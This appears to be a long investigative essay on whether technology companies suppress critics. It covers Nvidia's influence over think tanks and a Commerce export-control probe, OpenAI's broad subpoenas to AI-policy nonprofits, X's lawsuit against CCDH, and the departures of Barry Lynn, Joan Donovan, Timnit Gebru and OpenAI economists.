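The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, so smuggled chips would roughly triple China's additions if America's stayed the same. If the United States also allowed exports of an advanced chip then under discussion, it would add about twice as much as China. The estimate appeared in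 autumn 2025, when Adler was writing about researchers' fears.

Other critics were blunter. Aaron Bartnick of Columbia University wrote an article titled *The Nvidia Chip Deal Is a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Bartnick, 2025). According to Astral Codex Ten, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation called Nvidia itself a national security risk. In June 2026, the former official David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. He credited the export controls with much of this lead (Feith, 2026).

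Some of these people had little to fear. Matt Pottinger, who signed the 2025 letter, was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In January 2026 he told Congress that selling H200s would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Nvidia would have trouble ending his career, so his speaking out is very weak evidence that a 27-year-old researcher on a two-year contract would feel free to do the same.

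The case of Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, is a better test. He commented under his own name for a WIRED article about Huang's lobbying, which CSET lists as *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (CSET, 2026). Six months later he commented, again by name, for an article about Nvidia's Chinese partners and their sales to organisations linked to China's military, which CSET also advertised (*Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, CSET, 2026). CSET could have left both articles off its website if it was worried about angering Nvidia.

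In September 2026, C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published a report on how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. C4ADS (2026) traced purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. The report appeared two months before the scandal over Huang, when Nvidia was still at the height of its influence. The articles that followed the scandal are weaker evidence of courage. When Pottinger and Liza Tobin asked, in a 13 November piece listed on FDD's *Nvidia* page, whether it was the most serious scandal of the Trump era, Huang had already resigned and several congressional committees were investigating.

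All this rules out a general silence, but not the partial chill that Daymude and colleagues model, in which some people soften their work and others carry on. An analyst might write freely about smugglers but avoid asking what Nvidia knew about its customers. Much of the published work is about smuggling routes, Chinese buyers and the government's rules, while journalists did most of the reporting on Nvidia's own conduct. Fear could explain that, but so could journalists' better sources inside companies.

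Interviewers may have held back too. A ChinaTalk writer counted more than fifteen podcasts longer than an hour that Huang had appeared on since October 2022, and found that almost none seriously raised chips and China. He was particularly annoyed with John Hamre, head of the think tank CSIS, who spent part of his interview joking about his own brain scan. Hamre may have been protecting his access to Huang, or just being polite. Patel, by contrast, spent more than half an hour pressing Huang hard on chip sales to China. When Patel offered to change the subject, Huang told him he was enjoying it.

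More than a year after Adler's account, no researcher appears to have said publicly, under their own name, that Nvidia made them lose a job or drop a paper. November 2026 would have been a good time to say so, because Nvidia was in disgrace and Congress was looking for witnesses. The lack of such claims is weak evidence against the stronger allegations. But the board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, so anyone who had been afraid of him before soon had reason to be afraid again.

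### The Megaspeed inquiry

The November 2026 reports describe pressure on officials, not scholars. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security suspected it of smuggling them into China. Shortly before he resigned, Huang admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who US officials believe worked for Chinese intelligence.

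In August 2025, a month after the call with Senate staff, Teter emailed the agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following standard procedure. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the investigation. This account comes from the New York Times, as summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026).

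Bloomberg's account is less flattering to Kessler. It reported that Teter called him to ask whether the bureau was involved in Singapore's detention of the executive. According to *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), staff then faced limits on their inquiry and had to send any requests for Nvidia through Kessler. The two accounts are compatible if Kessler thought that following the rules meant controlling all contact with the company. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Teter had not known about Huang's relationship.

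Both news organisations reported that the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. On 16 November 2026 the two departments published their own account. They said Commerce had opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company together with the Singaporean authorities. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) complained of "inaccurate information" in the press but did not identify any, and did not mention Teter.

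Their chronology weakens the most sinister reading of Teter's email. If Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, he wasn't trying to save a customer in August. He may have wanted to know how much trouble Nvidia itself was in, which is part of a general counsel's job, although going straight to the investigating agents was an odd way to find out. Prosecutors also normally take over a case that has become criminal. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) points out that unnamed officials supplied most of the story and that no charges are public.

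The episode makes it a little more plausible that Nvidia complained about the Commerce staff member. It suggests that the company's top lawyer could reach the head of the relevant bureau and was willing to approach the people below him. It doesn't make the rumours about think tanks any more plausible.

Congress may be able to find out more. Huang faced House lawmakers on 1 December and, according to Mast, told them that on export compliance "the buck stops" with Teter, who faced them the next day (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, are already looking into Nvidia's contacts with Commerce. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has asked for "answers on Nvidia's influence campaign". If the Democrats' document requests cover Nvidia's messages about RAND and about the dismissed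 staff member, the documents could show what the company asked the department to do.

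## Were OpenAI's subpoenas meant to silence its critics?

Unlike the rumours about Nvidia and think tanks, OpenAI's dispute with its critics is well documented. In 2025 the company sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, and one of its executives later published its requests to two of them. OpenAI demanded far more than it needed to find out whether Elon Musk, its co-founder and now its rival, was funding these groups. It is harder to establish that OpenAI wanted to silence them, because nobody outside the company has seen what it told its lawyers to do.

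### The lawsuit behind the demands

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, when it was a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, which its board rejected.

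OpenAI countersued that April, alleging that Musk was trying to harm it through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and a "sham bid". On 12 August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed these counterclaims to proceed, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to question outsiders, because if Musk was running a harassment campaign, groups attacking OpenAI at the same time might have been part of it.

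Those groups also had their own reasons to criticise OpenAI. The company was trying to restructure so that investors could hold a more conventional stake, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to allow it. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, supported some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI by filing an amicus brief (a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case). The Midas Project, whose founder Tyler Johnston is its only employee, helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. It also organised an open letter about the restructuring that gathered more than 10,000 signatures.

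Encode was also working on SB 53, a California bill to make large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Encode thought this would exempt the largest developers from much of the law. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September.

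Most of the subpoenaed groups do advocacy as well as research, and some do little research. But *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and an academic writing a history of the company would have similar notes to protect.

### What OpenAI asked for

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists seven known subpoena recipients: Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. NBC News also counted at least seven in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Both counts include only groups willing to come forward, so there may have been others.

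*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces in full the nine requests that OpenAI made to Encode. Five concerned links with Musk or, in some cases, with the Future of Life Institute, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A sixth concerned bids for OpenAI. The mention of Meta makes some sense because Musk had named Zuckerberg as someone he talked to about financing his bid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025).

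The other three requests had no such limit. OpenAI asked for the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates; all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance or structure; and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including anything that involved Musk. Because "including" introduces Musk only as an example, the last request would also cover an email about SB 53 to a state senator's office, even if the email never mentioned him.

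OpenAI asked The Midas Project for its funders and its documents on the restructuring, but not for anything on SB 53. Johnston said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for everything on two other California bills: SB 1047, a safety bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring.

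### At the door

*OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI addressed one subpoena to Encode and another to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena in August as Calvin was sitting down to dinner with his wife.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the visit was not unusual. He said that the company's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often serve legal papers as a part-time job, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. The two men disagree about whether Calvin should have expected the deputy. But serving papers at someone's home is common, so the visit is weak evidence of intimidation. The decision to subpoena an employee as well as his employer is better evidence. Personal legal threats chilled people most in Penney's survey.

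Johnston wrote that he "got a knock at my door in Oklahoma", but he told Field that he was travelling in California on 19 August when his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. The man worked for a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations, and Johnston eventually received the two 15-page subpoenas by email.

The costs were more serious. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of that year's income. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason. He told Field that this was "another way of constraining speech". Without insurance,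 he would have to pay for any future legal dispute himself, even one with a different company, so publishing critical reports is now riskier for him.

The subpoenas may also have frightened people who never received one. A former OpenAI employee who talks to a watchdog in confidence has to consider whether the company could get hold of the notes, because even if the watchdog fights a subpoena, it might lose.

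### How a third-party subpoena works

In an American federal lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can write and sign a subpoena to someone outside the case without asking the judge. Anyone who ignores it risks being held in contempt of court. But a recipient who objects in writing, normally within 14 days, can withhold the disputed documents unless the lawyer who sent the subpoena persuades a judge to order their release. In the meantime, the lawyers usually negotiate a shorter list of documents.

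The recipient can also ask the court to quash (cancel) or narrow the subpoena. A judge in the same California district restated the rules in a 2026 ruling published by FindLaw. A court must quash or modify a subpoena that allows too little time, makes someone travel too far, demands privileged material or "subjects a person to undue burden". It can also issue a protective order, such as one that lets only the lawyers see certain names. A lawyer who doesn't take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden may have to pay the recipient's costs.

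People need a lawyer to use these protections. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the nonprofits would face large bills whether they answered the subpoenas or fought them, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Under Schauer's theory, such costs will deter even people who expect to win. A large company spends very little to draft a broad request, particularly when it can send nearly the same one to seven groups.

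Political groups have a further defence under the First Amendment, often called associational privilege. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force a civil rights organisation to hand over its members' names, because members who had been publicly identified had lost jobs and faced violence. The First Amendment can also limit what a company demands in a subpoena, because the company needs a judge to enforce it and the judge's order is government action.

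The leading case for California's federal courts is Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010), in which opponents of the state's ban on same-sex marriage sought internal messages from the campaign for the ban. The Ninth Circuit appeals court set out a two-step test. A group resisting such a request must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining it or speaking freely within it. If it does, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant, that the request is narrow and that the information isn't available elsewhere.

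OpenAI's request to identify every funder would probably have failed this test, since it could have asked about Musk alone. Encode's internal discussions of strategy on SB 53 also had a strong claim to protection. Its emails to lawmakers had a weaker claim, because the court in Perry limited its ruling to private messages among the people who had planned the campaign. But OpenAI would still have had to explain what those emails had to do with Musk.

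Researchers who aren't part of a campaign have some protection of their own. In 1998 Microsoft, while defending an antitrust suit, tried to get the interview notes of two business professors who were writing a book about its competitor Netscape. The First Circuit appeals court, in Boston, refused. It compared academics to journalists, whose work suffers if sources stop trusting them. But the court based its decision on a balance of interests, not an absolute privilege, and other courts have given researchers less protection. Tobacco companies had used subpoenas against scientists long before this case.

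### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon defended the subpoenas in two posts in October 2025, after Calvin described them publicly. He said that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". When people pointed to the request for "all" documents on SB 53, he replied that lawyers normally start with broad language and negotiate. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said it had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards.

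Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had made a similar argument earlier. She said the public should know whether the groups' funders held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That is a fair question to ask of any policy group. A billionaire who secretly paid critics to attack a competitor would corrupt the debate, and donor privacy would help him hide it.

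The suspicion was also more reasonable for some recipients than for others. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The company's owners, an elderly couple, said they had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street. The San Francisco Foundation told OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk, but OpenAI still subpoenaed it months later.

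Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed case against Kwon's explanation. He pointed out that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing amicus briefs. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one, and Page implied that she had not been subpoenaed. The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō hadn't filed briefs. The subpoenaed groups he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them on an open letter, so he wasn't neutral, but readers can check these points against the court record and the groups' websites.

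He also wrote that Encode's brief already contained funding information. Kwon may still have been right that Encode hadn't disclosed all its donors, since funding statements in briefs usually cover only who paid for the brief. But that would have justified a question about Musk's money, not a demand for Encode's messages about a bill.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who always behave aggressively and then failed to supervise them. OpenAI also sought documents from Meta, which called the request "overly burdensome" (Fortune, 2025). This supports Lee's explanation a little, because OpenAI can hardly have hoped to frighten a company of that size. But Kwon had the chance to blame overzealous lawyers and instead defended what they had done.

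The most likely explanation is probably that OpenAI believed, or half believed, that a rival was organising its critics, and used the lawsuit to find out everything it could about them. That would explain the questions about funders and the interest in SB 53 and the restructuring, without requiring a plan to silence anyone. But a company's lawyers would know that such demands worry small organisations, and OpenAI sent them while the bill was still being negotiated and two attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring.

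### Criticism from inside the company

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly on the day Calvin posted his account. He wrote that the episode didn't "seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public. He also warned that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

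His post shows that a senior employee found the subpoenas troubling, although he gave no sign of knowing how the company had decided to send them. His remark about the risk is also evidence of fear inside OpenAI, because he thought mild criticism might end his career there, though he may have been exaggerating. It is weaker evidence of fear among outside researchers, since employers generally expect staff to keep disputes private and outsiders don't owe OpenAI that loyalty.

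Helen Toner left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. She praised some of the company's safety work but criticised "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work", according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Steven Adler, who collected the rumours about Nvidia, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about the subpoenas.

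### What the court did

No judge appears to have ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits. Encode's lawyers objected, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says the lawyers on both sides were civil to each other, and that Encode denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He also said that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the two sides gather evidence, had closed. OpenAI could have asked the court to order Encode to comply, but apparently didn't. It may have concluded that it would lose or that the documents weren't worth the effort. Someone who thinks OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics could answer that the subpoenas had already intimidated them by then.

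In another part of the case, the court objected to OpenAI's demands for evidence. In August 2025 a judge who had let the company investigate Musk's attempts to buy it said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was pursuing. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery on the bid, and on Meta's part in it, had to wait. Calvin cited the judge's criticism in his own defence, and thezvi treated it as a rebuke for what OpenAI had demanded of Encode. The criticism shows that a judge thought OpenAI was overreaching, but the decision was about the bid, so it didn't settle whether Encode had to hand over its emails.

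The trial in spring 2026 didn't settle the question of Musk's links with the groups either. Shortly before it began, Musk dropped his fraud claims, which left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, Fortune (2026) reported. After three weeks of evidence, the jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed the claims. Musk had wanted the restructuring reversed and $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that by 26 May his lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims.

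The verdict concerned a missed deadline, so it is not evidence about who paid OpenAI's critics. The trial seems to have produced no evidence that Musk funded or directed the campaigns against the restructuring, and the groups that publicly answered the accusation have denied it. Encode and others withheld documents, so such an arrangement could have stayed hidden. But more than a year after making the accusation, OpenAI has not published evidence for it.

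### Did the recipients go quiet?

The best-known recipients became more outspoken after they were subpoenaed. Calvin's thread drew far more attention to Encode than a blog post about SB 53 would have, and Johnston was still giving interviews about his subpoena in 2026. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation kept criticising OpenAI after it completed the restructuring in October 2025. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the company and the nonprofit that formally controls it were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

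In September, Calvin told the *San Francisco Standard* about the subpoena, but he didn't discuss its demand for his messages about SB 53 until Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman that he didn't want the story to be "about Encode and OpenAI fighting" when it should have been about the bill. Waiting was a lobbyist's tactical decision, but it still meant that legislators voted without knowing what OpenAI had asked for.

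Bell thought the subpoenas were also a distraction, because reporters were writing about them instead of the restructuring. Responding to a subpoena can take weeks away from an organisation's other work, even if it doesn't stop the organisation from speaking. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork while the attorneys general were deciding. He said it hadn't worked, but that it might have if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

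Anyone more easily intimidated by a subpoena probably wouldn't have told a reporter about it. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that many nonprofit leaders it contacted would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. They were responding to attacks from the White House's AI adviser as well as to OpenAI, so the subpoenas weren't the only cause. Still, the requests for anonymity suggest that other groups were frightened, even if the famous recipients weren't.

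### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

Grimmelmann compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits. In the best known, filed in July 2023, Musk's social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had published reports accusing X of letting hate speech and misinformation spread.

X sued CCDH over how it had collected data rather than for defamation, which would have required X to prove that the reports were false and that CCDH had known this or recklessly ignored it. The Supreme Court gave critics that protection in New York Times v. Sullivan. X said that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping the site, or using software to collect posts automatically. It also accused CCDH of getting into a commercial database of X posts with someone else's login, in violation of contracts and the federal law against computer hacking.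 X wanted CCDH to pay for the advertising it had lost after the reports came out, which it put at tens of millions of dollars.

In a joint brief with civil liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to punish criticism and collect damages for harm to their reputation. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case on 25 March 2024. In his *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024), he wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and he struck out the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts end such suits early.

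X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and others asked the court in a brief to uphold the dismissal, according to Nayar, writing for the foundation.

Breyer's decision gives researchers only limited protection. He found that X hadn't properly claimed the kind of loss that contract and hacking law compensate, because the advertisers had left over what CCDH said about the data. He didn't rule that researchers may scrape X whenever they like, and a company that could show that scraping had crashed its servers would have a stronger case.

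CCDH risked much more than the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, because a defeat could have bankrupted it. But it got a published ruling that other researchers can show to their lawyers. Encode and The Midas Project have no such ruling because OpenAI dropped the matter before a judge could decide it, so the next small group to receive a similar subpoena will have to argue the issue from the beginning.

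The lawsuit worried researchers who had nothing to do with CCDH. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a survey in which researchers described more than 100 studies of X that they had cancelled, suspended or changed. Many said they were afraid the company would sue them. But X had also begun charging high prices for data that researchers used to get for free, and the cost probably stopped more of the studies than the lawsuit did.

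## Have technology companies' critics lost jobs or been kept from publishing?

Several critics of large technology companies have lost their jobs. The two best-known cases outside the companies were at the think tank New America in 2017 and at Harvard in 2023. In each case the institution made the decision itself, and no public document shows that a company or donor asked for it. Researchers at Google and OpenAI have also left or lost their jobs after disputes over what they could publish or tell outsiders. Those cases are harder to judge because a company can usually decide what its own staff publish.

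### Google and New America

Google and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, were major donors to New America. Schmidt had sat on the think tank's first board and later chaired it. By 2017 he, his foundation and Google had given it nearly $20 million, according to Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*

Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a New America programme that studied monopolies and had eight full-time staff. In June 2016 it held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke about the power of large companies. Shortly before the conference, New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, reminded Lynn by email that she was "trying to expand our relationship with Google" and told him he was "imperilling funding for others". She was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and wanted to know why nobody had warned the company about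 the conference.

Lynn replied that the event was public and that his team didn't normally alert companies to its events or articles, according to The Intercept (2017), which obtained his side of the exchange. He had already made one concession by discouraging Warren's plan to give the speech at New America's annual conference, because it might make senior people uncomfortable.

On 27 June 2017, the European Commission fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the fine. The New York Times later reported that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter, and the statement disappeared from New America's website for a while. On 29 June, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She gave him two months to find it a new home and proposed that they agree on "a common narrative" in which neither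 side disparaged the other. Lynn instead went to the Times, which published the story on 30 August. New America dismissed him the same day.

Nobody seems to deny that Schmidt was annoyed, but the two sides disagree about whether he made a threat. Lynn wrote in *I Criticized Google. It Got Me Fired. That's Corporate Power* (2017) that, according to Slaughter, Schmidt was threatening to withdraw his name and substantial funding. His colleague Sarah Miller went further in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), alleging that Schmidt had told Slaughter that either Lynn's team or the money would go. But Miller was apparently repeating Lynn's account of what Slaughter had told him. Lynn told Axios only that Google and Schmidt "were not happy and that there were big problems".

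A Google spokesperson told Axios that Schmidt had never threatened to cut funding and had no part in the decision, and that Google's funding for 2017 hadn't changed. The unchanged funding is weak evidence against a threat, because Schmidt would have had no reason to carry one out once Lynn's team was leaving. It isn't clear whether he complained by phone, as Cohen describes, or by email, as Farrell describes in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee*. An email would be the best evidence of what Schmidt wanted, but if there was one, it doesn't appear to be public.

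In her statement for New America (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". She blamed Lynn's repeated failure to meet the think tank's standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". The 2016 emails support her claim that she had been unhappy with him for over a year. But they also show that she wanted him to give advance notice partly so that New America could warn Google. In a recording that Cohen quotes, she told a staff meeting after the story broke that "basic courtesy" meant giving donors a "heads-up" about really bad news. Slaughter may sincerely have believed that she was dismissing Lynn for being a difficult colleague, even if she found him difficult largely because he upset a donor.

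Like the think-tank director in the earlier example, Slaughter also had reason to worry about money. New America took in $38 million in 2016, about $4.6 million (12 percent) of it from corporations. It had no endowment, and going into 2017 it privately forecast that its net assets would fall by $11 million.

Two other episodes suggest that donors' feelings mattered at New America. The head of the battery company Sakti3 called Slaughter about possibly funding the think tank and complained about an exposé that Steve LeVine, a fellow there, was reporting. Slaughter passed the objections to LeVine's editor and later apologised to him. Another fellow, Franklin Foer, told Cohen that New America's chief fundraiser had panicked about how Google would react to his book on the dangers of big technology companies. Foer heard this second-hand. A New America spokesman said that people at the meeting remembered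 it differently and that the think tank had funded the book's writing and promoted it heavily.

Some evidence also supports Slaughter's side. New America's board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with the organization. Most of the employees he interviewed trusted its intellectual independence, and they generally didn't think a funder had forced Lynn out. One of the board's co-chairs suggested that Lynn had made New America a scapegoat to advance his own interests. But Huggett was working for the board, and some interviewees were less reassuring, including one who told him, "We do stifle internal critics: Sometimes we fire them."

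Lynn continued his work, and by mid-September he was running the independent Open Markets Institute. Morris (2017), in *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*, called him a "canny PR strategist" and possibly also a man of principle. Lina Khan, one of his researchers, became head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021. Several fellows left New America. The organization started to disclose how much each donor gave and for what purpose, but chose not to adopt a policy on whether staff should warn donors about unwelcome work.

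Lynn's case at New America is the closest precedent for the rumours about Nvidia and AI think tanks. Lynn was recommending policies that threatened a donor's business, and the executive who decided about his job was trying to raise more money from that donor. Lynn was better placed than most AI policy analysts, though, because he had a national reputation and took a whole team with him.

### Joan Donovan's complaint against Harvard

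Joan Donovan led a project on online misinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School. In late 2021 she began working on the Facebook Files, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen copied before leaving the company. Bajak (2023) reported that around the same time, a foundation run by Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave Harvard $500 million. The Kennedy School later closed Donovan's project, and she left in August 2023.

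That December she filed a complaint with the Massachusetts attorney general and the US Department of Education. In the complaint, which Whistleblower Aid (2023) published, she alleged that the school's leaders had targeted her and her team to protect "high-value donors" with ties to Meta, Facebook's parent company. The Kennedy School, whose dean was Douglas Elmendorf, had authority over the decision.

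The exhibits include an email from the school's personnel office about her contract, which ran to the end of 2024. They support her claim that the school ended her job about sixteen months early, but the contract date doesn't show why.

The school explained that its research projects need a faculty leader and that Donovan was a staff member. It said it had looked for a professor to take over, found none, and given the project more than a year to wind down, according to Fast Company Middle East. Most of her team stayed on in research roles. The school also said it had received none of the Chan-Zuckerberg money, which went to the university for an unrelated AI initiative. Donovan said she knew of no search for a new leader and had raised $12 million for the project herself. Harvard's emails could show whether anyone looked for a replacement, but they don't seem to be public.

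The timing is much less suspicious than at New America, where the decision came two days after the fine. The Kennedy School took well over a year to close the project. A university might move slowly to avoid attention, but one would also expect a slow closure if the problem really was the lack of a professor.

Donovan told the Columbia Journalism Review that the result was the same whether Meta had pressured Elmendorf, the dean, or he had simply realised that rich donors would dislike her work. That is true for her project, but the difference matters when judging Meta. If someone at Meta called Elmendorf, that was informal pressure. If he acted on his own guess about how donors would react, Harvard silenced a researcher out of fear, and Meta may not have known. A spokesperson for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, said it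 had "no involvement" in her departure.

Later evidence has weakened Donovan's case. Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who led the work on the archive of Facebook documents, rejected Donovan's account and said Meta had no influence over the archive. In 2024 the *Chronicle of Higher Education* published an investigation in which former colleagues also disputed parts of Donovan's story. Neither agency that received the complaint appears to have announced a finding.

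Harvard released the archive, though Donovan considered it less ambitious and less open than the one she had planned. She moved to Boston University and told GBH News (2023) that she had been "duped" into thinking Harvard would protect her.

### Timnit Gebru's paper at Google

When a company holds back its own researchers' findings, readers may mistake the papers it does publish for everything those researchers found.

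Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team studying AI ethics. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy needed to train the models, the prejudices in their training text and the risk that readers would mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was investing heavily in these models. Its managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

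Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what their objections were, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said the company had fired her. Emails from both sides were soon leaked or deliberately released, so the sequence of events is fairly clear.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said Google blocked the paper because it was submitted for review a day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks, and because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. The complaint about missing research could be an ordinary scientific objection, but reviewers usually respond to those by asking for changes, and Gebru said managers gave her no chance to discuss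 any. That December, Reuters reported that Google had added a further review for "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors to "strike a positive tone". This makes it more likely that the company was worried about its image as well as the paper's quality.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the company had handled Timnit Gebru's departure, and Google later changed some of its procedures. It also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

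The paper still came out in March 2021. It lists four authors and includes a note that some of the seven people who wrote it had to remove their names because of their employer. Google therefore kept some of its staff from taking credit but failed to stop publication, and the dispute made the paper famous. Gebru founded her own research institute later that year with foundation money.

### OpenAI's economists

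In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI, such as findings on the jobs it might replace. At least two members of the economics team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to sources cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

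Jason Kwon, the executive who had defended the subpoenas to nonprofits two months earlier, responded in an internal message seen by WIRED that OpenAI should talk about "hard subjects". But he added that it was "not just a research institution" and that people expected it to take responsibility for AI's effects. His message reads more like a case for caution than an order to withhold findings. OpenAI's spokesman, Rob Friedlander, denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

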